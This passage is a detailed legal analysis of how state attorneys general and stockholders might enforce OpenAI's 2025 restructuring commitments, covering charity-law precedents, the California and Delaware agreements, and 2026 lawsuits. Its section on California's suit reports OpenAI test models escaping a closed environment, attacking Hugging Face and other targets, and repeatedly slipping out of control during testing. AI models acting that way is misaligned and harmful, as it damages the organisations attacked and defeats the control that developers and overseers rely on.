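In 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general used authority over a charity to influence a large company. The trust that supports the Milton Hershey School planned to sell its controlling stake in Hershey Foods, the chocolate maker. In a petition that Brody cites, the attorney general asked a court to make any sale conditional on the court's approval. The court halted the sale in September, and the trust gave it up. At OpenAI, an attorney general would more often need a court to order the charity to act, and courts are warier of doing that than of blocking an action, as the Pennsylvania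 court did.

The plan is most likely to fail at the third step, because courts defer to directors. A judge won't overrule a charity's board merely for deciding badly, and the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling in the Kirby case illustrates how much leeway a board can have. Fred Kirby ran his family's charity and also chaired Alleghany, a company whose stock made up 80% of the charity's assets. He left two of the charity's three membership seats empty for eleven years, although its certificate required him to fill them. He then secretly gave seats to his wife and four children, and together they voted his siblings off the board. The attorney general joined the siblings in challenging Kirby's conduct, and also challenged a 1985 deal in which the charity swapped its Alleghany shares for American Express shares that Alleghany owned, but he lost on every point.

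One of his complaints was that Fred Kirby had voted the charity's shares to elect himself to the boards of Alleghany and other companies. The court knew of no rule against this, as long as it did not harm the charity. The dual directors therefore do not breach their duty merely by using the Foundation's Class N stock to appoint themselves.

The court was stricter about deals between the charity and a company in which the charity's directors had an interest. Those directors must prove that the deal was entirely fair, in both the negotiations and the price. If independent directors have approved the deal, the attorney general must prove that it was wrong, though the court would examine their approval more closely than it would a business's. A special committee of Kolter and Christiano would therefore make the Foundation more likely to act, but would also make a decision not to act harder to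 challenge.

This rule would help an attorney general if the Foundation agreed to weaken the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, because the nine dual directors would be on both sides. It is less clear whether the rule applies when the SSC allows a model's release or the Foundation's board keeps a company director in place, since neither is a deal in the ordinary sense. An attorney general could argue that the conflict is just as bad, which seems right in principle, but the Kirby ruling was about a share swap and does not settle the point. An attorney general could also lose under the stricter test. The Kirby directors passed it even though the charity never got an investment bank's opinion on the price, and Alleghany saved $26 million in tax.

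Deference to a charity's directors has a limit. They have a "special duty" to advance its goals, and they exceed their powers if they take any action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals. The SSC might well exceed its powers if it approved a model without safeguards after the company's own tests found that the model could help amateurs make a biological weapon. It probably would not if the tests were inconclusive, especially as the directors could reply that the mission also requires people to have the benefits of AI.

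Attorneys general have a stronger case when they enforce definite rules. Fred Kirby plainly broke the certificate by leaving seats empty, and the court thought that a timely suit to make him fill them would have succeeded. But he had since filled them, so the court had nothing left to order. OpenAI could likewise end a suit over an overdue report by publishing it.

Lawsuits are also slow compared with AI development. The Kirby siblings sued in August 1986, and the final ruling came in June 1991. In that time, an AI company would have replaced the disputed model many times. To affect a release, an attorney general would need a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, and to get one would have to persuade a judge at the outset that the claim was likely to succeed.

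### Acting on the company directly

An attorney general probably lacks standing to sue the company's own directors for breaching the safety clause, although such a suit would be quicker. In *Lefkowitz v. Lebensfeld* (1980), New York's attorney general sued a company and its directors on behalf of the ultimate beneficiaries of a charity that had received shares in the company as a gift. He alleged breach of duty and asked for dividends. The New York Court of Appeals held that he had no standing in those circumstances. The ruling does not bind courts in Delaware or California, and OpenAI's case differs because the charity controls the company, but it is an obvious precedent for OpenAI to cite.

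A later federal case may offer a way around this problem. According to a summary by the National Association of Attorneys General, a court in Rhode Island let Massachusetts's attorney general press a claim for breach of fiduciary duty in a 2010 dispute between a hospital and its former parent organization. The court reasoned that the attorney general supplements the trustees' role in asserting a charity's rights. By that reasoning, an attorney general might bring the Foundation's own contract claim against the company if the Foundation's board would not. This approach is more promising than suing as if the state were a stockholder, because the company made its promise to the charity. A Delaware or California court would still have to accept the theory.

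Delaware's attorney general also has a power over the company that does not depend on the Foundation. Section 284 of the state's corporation law lets the attorney general ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its powers. An attorney general could argue that a PBC that ignores its stated purpose is misusing a privilege the state gave it. But courts have reserved this penalty for sustained fraud or lawbreaking, and a single bad decision would fall far short. If the attorney general won, the court would wind up the company, and the Foundation could lose most of the value of its stake. Because everyone involved would know this, section 284 is not much use even as a threat.

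The most realistic direct claims come from laws unrelated to charity, such as those against deceptive business practices. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. The company itself owes these duties, so the state doesn't have to prove anything about the Foundation. But such laws protect the mission only when conduct that betrays it also violates them, and $1 million is a tiny sum for OpenAI.

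### California's memorandum as a contract

The memorandum lets California allege a broken agreement, which is simpler to prove than disloyalty. The attorney general's office and the Foundation are its only parties, but several of its promises concern what the company will do, such as keeping a majority of independent directors. If the company did not comply, California would have to sue the Foundation. The Foundation appoints the company's board, so it would find it hard to claim that it has no influence over the board.

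Paragraph 24 sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction the Foundation accepted in advance. Paragraph 6 may widen what that court can hear, because it requires the Foundation's board to ensure that the Foundation carries out its charitable purpose. California could therefore present almost any failure of charitable duty as also a breach of the memorandum. The memorandum sets no fines. Because it is not a court order, breaking it is not contempt of court, and California would first have to persuade a judge to order compliance.

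Some of the promises would be much easier to enforce than others. It is easy to check whether the SSC's chair sits on the company's board, but OpenAI's promise to keep taking measures against risks to "teens and others" sets no minimum. The company's independent directors must have no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but the company's board decides whether they have one. To challenge that decision, California would probably have to show that the board made it in bad faith.

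Paragraph 4 is ambiguous about whether the company must follow the OpenAI Charter or only publish it. It requires the company to publish the Charter, which the memorandum describes as the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission". In the Charter, OpenAI promises to help a rival that is close to AGI. If the company refused to do so, California could argue that it had stopped using the principles, and OpenAI could answer that it had promised only to publish them.

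The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days do not start until the notice is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The requirement does not give the attorney general a veto, so an attorney general who disliked the plan would have about three weeks to talk the Foundation out of it or go to court. The requirement does not cover model releases or, it seems, a stock market listing that leaves the rights of the Class N stock unchanged.

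The clause on headquarters is a reminder that an attorney general answers to voters as well as to a charity's beneficiaries. The memorandum's preamble emphasizes the thousands of jobs and the billion dollars a year that OpenAI brings to California, which matter far more to Californians than to humanity at large. OpenAI executives had reportedly said the company might leave the state if it did not get its way on the restructuring. According to Obsolete, Altman later said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. Even without a threat, California has a reason to be lenient with OpenAI, because it wants the company to stay.

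The regular meetings may be more useful than the notices. Senior people from the company must be available to the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI must supply "timely information" about its operations and its progress towards the mission. The Foundation must also send the office the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, so California can check the company's conduct against it even though the public cannot read it.

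The memorandum has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent. OpenAI therefore cannot end it on its own when a new attorney general takes office, though one more sympathetic to OpenAI could agree to release it. The attorney general also "reserves all rights and waives none", so California can still sue over anything else the Foundation does.

### Delaware's statement

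Delaware's Statement of No Objection covers almost the same subjects as California's agreement. Not For Private Gain matches 17 of its numbered paragraphs to California's, and the paragraph on the safety clause is nearly identical in both. The two documents differ mainly in legal form. California and the Foundation signed an agreement and chose a court. Delaware's document is, by its title, an official's statement that she does not object, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's commitments as a condition of issuing it. A press release from the Delaware governor's office, *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI*, calls it a settlement, which would normally be a contract, but a press release is weak evidence of a document's legal status.

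If the statement is not a contract, Delaware cannot sue simply because OpenAI broke a commitment. The attorney general would have to show that breaking it was also a breach of duty to the charity, or that OpenAI had won her approval with a false assurance. This limits Delaware less than it seems to, because the state never needed a contract to sue the Foundation's directors. Directors who made the state a promise and then ignored it would also look disloyal rather than mistaken. After the restructuring, Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

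### Whether a broken promise could reopen the restructuring

A broken promise could reopen the restructuring to challenge if OpenAI had misled the states from the start. California Attorney General Bonta's office investigated the plans for about a year and a half, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), and relied on what OpenAI told it. Under paragraph 22 of the memorandum, his agreement not to object depended on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts. If OpenAI had hidden any, California could challenge the restructuring as though it had never agreed. State law allows ten years for suits to enforce a charitable trust.

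The case is harder if OpenAI meant a promise when it made it but broke it later. No clause of California's memorandum automatically cancels the state's non-objection if OpenAI breaks a commitment in, say, 2028, although Obsolete reads both states' documents as making their non-objection depend on OpenAI meeting the conditions. A court would more naturally order OpenAI to keep the promise. There is a further obstacle in Delaware, because the state's Supreme Court wrote that an attorney general who fails to challenge a charity's transaction in effect ratifies it for the beneficiaries. A formal statement of no objection looks like an even clearer ratification, unless OpenAI obtained it by deception.

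Even a successful challenge probably would not bring back the old structure, because investors have since bought shares in the company and a court could not easily undo their purchases. When Delaware courts cannot practically reverse a transaction, they can award money instead. Suppose OpenAI had hidden figures showing that the Foundation deserved 30% of the company, not 26%. At the valuation of about $500 billion used in the restructuring, the four-point difference was worth about $20 billion, which a court might order the company to provide in cash or shares. This would make the Foundation richer but would not help it supervise the company.

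### The attorneys general in the release example

In the release example, an attorney general would first have to find out that the safety staff had advised a delay. This might come up at a quarterly meeting, or a member of the safety staff might report it. California's attorney general could then demand the relevant documents.

The memorandum would not help an attorney general much, because it does not oblige the SSC to halt any particular release. The attorney general would have to claim that the Foundation's directors failed the charity. If the SSC's members had read the warning, discussed it and concluded that the model was safe enough, a court would very probably defer to them. But if they had allowed the release because a competitor was about to launch, an attorney general could accuse them of disloyalty, not just bad judgment, for putting the company's interests before the charity's.

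Both offices already consider safety part of the charity's purpose. In September 2025 they warned OpenAI of "serious concerns" about ChatGPT, especially for children and teenagers, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. In their letter, which Obsolete quotes, they described safe deployment as "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and promised to enforce it.

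If the company had kept the warning from the SSC, the committee's members would have a good defence for what they had done so far. An attorney general could then send them a letter setting out the evidence and asking what they planned to do about it. After that they could not plead ignorance, and a refusal to reconsider would be much easier to challenge in court than the original decision. A judge would also be more willing to order a new review, by directors who had no part in the release, than to order the model's withdrawal. The letter alone might prompt that review, because the dual directors would have to consider the risk of being sued themselves.

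## What attorneys general have done since the restructuring

When Rob Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring, he promised in a statement quoted by LAist to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI's "adherence to its charitable mission". By December 2026 California had sued both the Foundation and the company, and Delaware had subpoenaed OpenAI. But California based its suit on laws that apply to any business, and neither state has publicly accused the Foundation's directors of failing the charity.

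### Requests for action before the summer of 2026

Neither state is publicly known to have used the 2025 agreements against OpenAI in the first nine months, although both OpenAI and its critics asked for investigations. In April 2026 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, urged the two attorneys general to look into "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Elon Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

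In May a coalition of critics called EyesOnOpenAI wrote to Bonta about the $20 billion contract with Cerebras, the chip company in which Altman and D'Angelo hold shares. According to a newspaper report carried by ArcaMax, the coalition called these holdings "evidence of self-dealing" and argued that OpenAI should have followed section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which sets out how a charity may approve a deal in which its directors have a financial interest.

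This was a real charity-law complaint, but a hard one to win. Section 5233 was written for charities incorporated in California, while the Foundation is a Delaware corporation whose directors' duties fall under Delaware law. The contract was also presumably with the company, not the Foundation. Bonta could still have asked whether the Foundation's directors looked after the charity's interest in the deal, but he has announced no such inquiry.

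The coalition also asked him to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance provides independent oversight. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, a coalition member, said in an Economic Security Project press release that the issue would remain "a potential liability for all current and future OpenAI investors" until he intervened.

### California's investigation and suit

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI realized its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

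Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI made the incident public. By comparison, his office had spent about a year and a half on the restructuring.

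The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation and the company as defendants and calls them both "OpenAI". Its caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares. Blocking a public road is a traditional example of a public nuisance.

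California argues that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment with known flaws, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that they had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

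In its complaint, California blames a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", which is close to what a plaintiff would allege in a suit over the mission. But the complaint's caption cites no charity law, and its opening summary mentions neither the mission nor the 2025 agreements. Bonta described the case in the same terms when he announced it. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public.

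California could still raise the mission in the case indirectly. A business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another law, so the state could argue that neglecting a charitable duty qualifies. The court would then face the same difficult questions about directors' duties that the state has so far avoided.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports that followed the incident. He has a point about the rest of the industry, since Not For Private Gain acknowledges that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems, although it considers OpenAI's incident arguably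 the most serious. Other companies' failures would not excuse a misleading statement by OpenAI, but they might help it argue that its testing was no worse than normal practice.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "continues to stonewall" and that it answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

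### Why California may have preferred consumer law

To change the company's behaviour through charity law, California would have to prove that the Foundation's directors failed the charity, and then rely on the Foundation to act. In this lawsuit the company is a defendant, so a judge could order it to change how it tests models and hold it in contempt if it disobeyed. California has to prove what OpenAI did and told the public, but not that any director was disloyal. The deference to charity boards that defeated Delaware's attorney general in the Kirby case should therefore matter much less.

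Xinhua reports that California also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, the return of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the alleged violations. The size of the penalty depends heavily on what counts as one violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation for each Californian who received a misleading assurance, a million such users would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion per defendant.

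The nuisance claim looks harder to win, because the state must show a threat to the public and not just to Hugging Face. OpenAI could point to Hugging Face's finding that the intruders had accessed only five customer datasets. But California alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information, and that any computer connected to the internet could be attacked.

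The caption doesn't cite SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. One reason may be the narrow scope of the Frontier Governance Framework, the policy OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with that law. Not For Private Gain calls the policy a "watered-down version" of the older Preparedness Framework and says it applies largely to models OpenAI has released externally. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental. The Preparedness Framework covers models in internal use, but by the group's account, the newer, weaker document is the one that exposes OpenAI to penalties under SB 53.

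Suing the Foundation puts Bonta in an odd position, because he represents the charity's beneficiaries but is asking a court to take money from the charity. A judgment against the company alone would also cost the Foundation money. At the Foundation's estimated stake of 22.3%, a $1 billion payment by the company would reduce the value of its shares by roughly $223 million. Safer testing may be worth that loss. In this suit, though, Bonta is acting for the general public, whose interests overlap with those of the Foundation's beneficiaries but are not legally the same.

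### Questions the suit leaves open

California could win without a court deciding whether OpenAI departed from its mission, what the safety clause means, what the Foundation's directors owed the public, or whether the memorandum is enforceable.

A charity case could start from these facts. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. But the safety clause binds the company's directors, and employees may have made these safety decisions without telling the board. If so, a plaintiff would have to argue that the directors failed to supervise, which is harder than proving that they chose revenue over safety.

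The Foundation's defence could reveal its role. If it argues that the company ran the tests without its involvement, it will be playing down the control over safety that it promised the attorneys general. If it argues that the SSC supervised the tests properly, California can ask what the committee knew and why it let them continue. The two defendants might therefore want to make different arguments, although nine people sit on both boards.

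Evidence from the case could support a later charity suit, because California reserved its rights in the memorandum. A settlement might prevent that suit, since OpenAI would have good reason to offer money and new testing rules in return for California giving up related claims, including claims about the mission. The settlement's release clause would list any claims California gave up, so it would matter as much to the mission as the penalty.

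California's approach would not work as well in the release example, because the model has injured nobody and the company may never have told the public that it follows its safety staff's advice. California could bring a similar claim about misleading statements if the company had described the model as thoroughly tested while hiding the staff's objections. If the company had said nothing, California would probably have to go back to charity law.

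### Compliance with the 2025 agreements

Neither attorney general appears to have published an assessment of whether OpenAI has kept the 2025 agreements. The most detailed public accounts come from critics. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain rated 20 commitments:

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; the Foundation's Class N stock; publication of the OpenAI Charter |
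| Presumed compliant | 8 | The SSC's approval right; directors' training; meetings with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The safety clause; resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | The annual mission report; a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board |

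The group found no definite breach, which counts for something in OpenAI's favour because the group opposes the restructuring. But it could confirm compliance with only five commitments, and four of those are easy for anyone to check, such as where OpenAI has its headquarters. The fifth is the SSC's power over releases, which the group confirmed from Kolter's testimony. "Presumed compliant" usually means that OpenAI has disclosed nothing and nobody has seen a sign of trouble.

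Some ratings depend on how strictly one reads the promise. Altman is the only member of the company's board who also works in its management, so most of its directors are independent if that only means not working in management. Not For Private Gain questions the other directors' independence because of their business ties to OpenAI, but under the memorandum the company's board decides who is independent.

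The *OpenAI Report Card*, from October 2026, is harsher. On AI safety, it concludes that OpenAI "removed safety from its mission and has dismantled safety teams since". It counts four such teams, including a Preparedness team that OpenAI dissolved shortly before the Hugging Face incident. That is worrying evidence about the company's priorities, but weaker evidence that it broke an agreement. The agreements do not require any particular team, and OpenAI removed the word "safety" from a tax form, not from the certificate that legally defines the mission. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "compliant" with its commitment to keep the mission unchanged.

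The scorecard also treats staffing the SSC as the Foundation's duty under the memorandum. But the memorandum puts the main burden on the company, which must supply what the Foundation reasonably needs. If the Foundation has never asked for staff, the company may have complied even if the SSC had no staff. The attorneys general would then have a complaint about the Foundation's directors.

In September, Not For Private Gain could only presume that OpenAI and the attorneys general were meeting, because nothing about the meetings was public. The same paragraph of the memorandum promises the state "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. California has since sued, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI withheld details of dozens of incidents. If it did, it may have broken that promise too. But the complaint's opening pages describe the withholding as a failure to answer subpoenas, not as a breach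 of the memorandum.

### The annual mission report

The 2025 agreements require the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had published none by September 2026 and seems to have published none since, although the first anniversary of the restructuring passed on 28 October.

This looks like a missed deadline, but OpenAI could argue that it isn't. "At least annually" could mean within 12 months of the restructuring, or it could mean one report for each year, written after the year ends. In September, Not For Private Gain wrote that the first report was due "soon" because the first year was nearly over, but it did not give a date. On either reading, a delay of a few weeks would be weak grounds for a lawsuit.

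The report's contents will matter more than its timing. The group wants to know how the company told the SSC about earlier security failures, what staff and money the SSC receives, and how OpenAI would carry out its promise to help a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI. The agreements do not explicitly require this detail. A promotional account of grants and medical research might satisfy their wording while giving the public almost no information about control of the company. The attorneys general could press for more at their regular meetings, and they already have access to some nonpublic documents.

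### Delaware's subpoena

Delaware has done less in public than California. Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware's Department of Justice had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena after the Hugging Face attack. There is no public sign that the department has since sued.

The subpoena could matter to the mission because the documents could support a case about the charity's directors as well as one about deceiving consumers. Delaware, like California, can sue businesses that deceive consumers, but its courts are also the natural place to decide what the directors of a Delaware charity should have done. Minutes showing that the SSC learned of the escaped models in June and did nothing would help a charity claim. If records showed instead that management kept the problem from the SSC, they would support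 a case against the company.

Delaware also has more reason than California to bring a charity case, because its Statement of No Objection may not be an enforceable contract.

### Other states' suits and inquiries

Many other states have taken action against OpenAI, mostly over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida sued first, in June 2026. Its attorney general alleges that OpenAI and Altman put speed and commercial gain ahead of users' safety, and that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence. The suit has ten counts, according to PPC Land, and its defendants include Altman, the company and the Foundation.

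Later that month, 42 attorneys general opened a joint investigation, a few days after OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing. New York subpoenaed records on advertising, personal data, the treatment of minors and internal policies, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). Eight more states sued in October over dangerous medical advice, harm to children and the encouragement of paranoia or violence. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes a lawsuit Texas brought under its consumer protection laws.

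The Hugging Face attack led to a second group of inquiries. On 4 August several states wrote to OpenAI about the attack (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), demanding that it stop the tests until it could run them safely, according to MLex (2026). Later in August the Alabama Attorney General issued a subpoena under the state's consumer law, announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The subpoena defines "OpenAI" to include the Foundation and its board members.

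In these cases, Florida and Alabama want to protect their own residents from deceptive or dangerous products, not enforce the Foundation's charitable purpose. They name the Foundation because it controls the business. Neither state signed the 2025 agreements, and the Foundation is not incorporated or based in either one.

Their suits could still advance the mission, for instance by making ChatGPT safer for children. But OpenAI could settle them all with better age checks and clearer warnings, without changing how it tests its most powerful models or how the Foundation supervises the company.

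The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that in October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, demanded documents on OpenAI's safety incidents. Ten state attorneys general have also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's business dealings before the listing. That request is mainly meant to protect future investors, whose interests may conflict with the mission.

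### What might make the two states act

Voters in California and Delaware elected attorneys general in November 2026, and the new terms begin in January 2027. Bonta sued 13 days after the election, too late for the suit to affect the result. Whoever holds the two offices then will control California's suit and Delaware's inquiry, and can continue, settle or drop them. A public lawsuit is harder to drop quietly than an investigation, so California's suit is more likely than Delaware's inquiry to survive a change of priorities.

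Public opinion probably pushes both offices towards consumer law, because voters readily understand a hack or a chatbot that harms a teenager. They are less likely to reward an official for proving that nine people failed to keep two sets of fiduciary duties separate. The number of states investigating OpenAI also makes it politically safer for any one of them to act, but only California and Delaware have the 2025 agreements to enforce.

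Bonta and Jennings also approved the restructuring. If either alleged that the Foundation did not really control the company, critics would ask why they had accepted a structure with nearly identical boards. A suit over hacking avoids that criticism. An attorney general who had no part in the 2025 agreements might find it easier to say that those agreements had failed.

Cost also discourages a suit against the Foundation's directors. The caption of California's complaint lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta, even though that case avoids most of the difficult questions about charity law. A suit against the directors would need specialists in corporate governance as well as AI, and any money recovered would normally go back to the charity, whereas civil penalties for unfair competition go to the government. Delaware's office is much smaller than California's and had to hire outside lawyers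 and bankers just to review the restructuring.

California's economic interest in OpenAI has not prevented a lawsuit. The state benefits from OpenAI's jobs, and LAist reported that the AI boom has increased the state's tax revenue from big technology companies. OpenAI's planned listing could bring in more, since employees who sell their shares would owe state tax on their gains. New rules for testing models would threaten little of this revenue. A suit that asked a court to replace the Foundation's directors might delay the listing, so the state's economic interest may discourage a charity case more than it discouraged the suit Bonta brought.

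Delaware's interest is in keeping OpenAI incorporated there, rather than in hosting its offices. Companies incorporated in Delaware provide a large share of the state's revenue through fees and taxes, and they can reincorporate elsewhere, as Tesla did in 2024. The Office of the Governor of Delaware celebrated that OpenAI still called the state its "corporate home". Senator Chris Coons said in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) that the agreement reinforced Delaware's position "at the forefront of corporate governance".

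That gives Delaware a reason to avoid frightening companies with an aggressive suit against a board. It also gives the state a reason to act if OpenAI openly ignores the agreement, because investors and founders choose Delaware partly for its reliable corporate law. Delaware is therefore more likely to enforce a clear promise, such as the Foundation's right to appoint the company's directors, than to contest the SSC's judgment about a particular model.

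## Minority stockholders and Delaware's public benefit law

Apart from the corporation itself, only stockholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its public benefit against other interests. OpenAI's minority stockholders can therefore sue the company's directors without going through the charity, whereas an attorney general normally has to go through it. But until the company lists its shares, few of these stockholders own enough stock to sue over the balancing requirement, and those few would mostly gain if the company put profit before the mission.

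### Directors' duties and protections

The rules are in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, and section 365(a) contains the balancing requirement. Before the restructuring, Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* argued that the charter had to give the mission priority because even directors chosen by a nonprofit may put profit first. The safety clause now gives it that priority, but only for safety and security issues.

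*Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020), a guide for practising lawyers, describes two ways a stockholder can allege a breach. The stockholder can claim that the directors stopped pursuing one of the three interests, or pursued it so weakly that they were consciously disregarding it. Or the stockholder can accept that the directors pursued all three but claim that they made a trade-off no rational person would make.

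Both claims would be hard to prove at OpenAI. The company can always point to something it does for the mission, such as its safety research or the free version of ChatGPT. Because the mission is so broad, a rational person could defend most commercial decisions as good for humanity.

Section 365(b) gives no claim to people who do not own stock. Directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. An illustrator who loses work to ChatGPT is probably among the people whose interests the board must weigh, but cannot sue if the board ignores those interests.

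The same subsection protects directors against stockholders' claims. A balancing decision satisfies their duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If the company's board made an informed and disinterested decision to end free access to ChatGPT to raise profits, a plaintiff would have to show that no sensible person would have approved it.

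Under Section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not in itself give a director a conflict of interest, so a director with $50 million in shares can still decide how much weight stockholders' returns deserve. Business ties are a better basis for a challenge. For example, a plaintiff could argue that Bret Taylor had a personal interest in what OpenAI charges Sierra, the company he runs.

Directors without a conflict are also unlikely to pay damages. Section 102(b)(7) of the corporation law lets a company's certificate excuse directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. The for-profit company's certificate does this, according to Fried and Reiter. Under section 365(c), a director without a conflict who fails to balance interests properly has not acted disloyally or in bad faith for this purpose, unless the certificate provides otherwise. A plaintiff would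 therefore normally have to seek an injunction.

Section 366 requires the company to send stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives for the public benefit, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards and an assessment of the company's success. This is more specific than the annual public report that the 2025 agreements require. The first statement is presumably due by October 2027. If the board has set no objectives by then, a plaintiff could use that as evidence that it is not pursuing the mission.

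### Who owns enough stock to sue

Under section 367, plaintiffs can sue over the balancing requirement only if they own at least 2% of the corporation's outstanding shares, alone or together, on the day they file. If the corporation is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's valuation at $852 billion in June 2026, which makes 2% worth about $17 billion. This figure is approximate because the statutory threshold is based on shares rather than dollar value. Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that the original certificate authorized about 23.4 billion shares. If the company had issued all of them, 2% would have been about 468 million shares.

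OpenAI has not published a full list of its stockholders, so the estimates below start from the holdings at the restructuring and assume that the $122 billion funding round of early 2026 diluted everyone equally. In that round SoftBank and Nvidia each agreed to invest $30 billion, and Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion if certain conditions were met. SoftBank already held about 11% of the company.

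| Holder | Estimated stake | Value at $852 billion | Enough to sue alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 23% | $197 billion | Yes |
| The Foundation | 22% | $190 billion | Yes |
| SoftBank | 13% | $110 billion | Yes |
| Nvidia | 3.5% | $30 billion | Yes |
| Amazon | 1.8% to 5.9% | $15 billion to $50 billion | Only if it invested more than the first $15 billion |
| Employees and other investors | About a third in total | About $275 billion in total | Unknown, but probably very few |

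Employees could combine their shares, but if each held $10 million in stock, about 1,700 of them would have to join. Some investors hold their interest through a fund that owns the shares, and the fund's manager would normally decide whether to sue.

Microsoft's own stockholders cannot avoid the minimum. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo discuss the "double derivative" suit, in which a stockholder of a parent company enforces a claim that belongs to its subsidiary. Delaware allows this only if the parent owns all of the subsidiary or controls a majority of it, and Microsoft owns less than a quarter of OpenAI. The Foundation controls the company but has no stockholders to bring such a suit.

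### The planned stock market listing

A listing would reduce the minimum holding from about $17 billion to $2 million, or roughly 1/426,000 of the company at the June valuation. Thousands of investors could then meet the minimum on their own, as could a group of 200 people with $10,000 each.

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted the registration document for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It had not decided on timing and said that "it may be a while". *IPO Delayed* (Duprey, 2026) reports that in September Altman called going public in 2026 "ill-advised". By 1 December OpenAI had moved the expected date to the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

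Meanwhile, OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it expected in a $30 billion round at $1.4 trillion or more. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) put the amount raised by early December at about $11 billion. Investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue are leading the round, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).

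At the new valuation, the 2% stake needed to sue over the balancing requirement would be worth $25 billion. The new investors' $20 billion would buy only 1.6%, so even together they could not sue unless some of them already owned shares.

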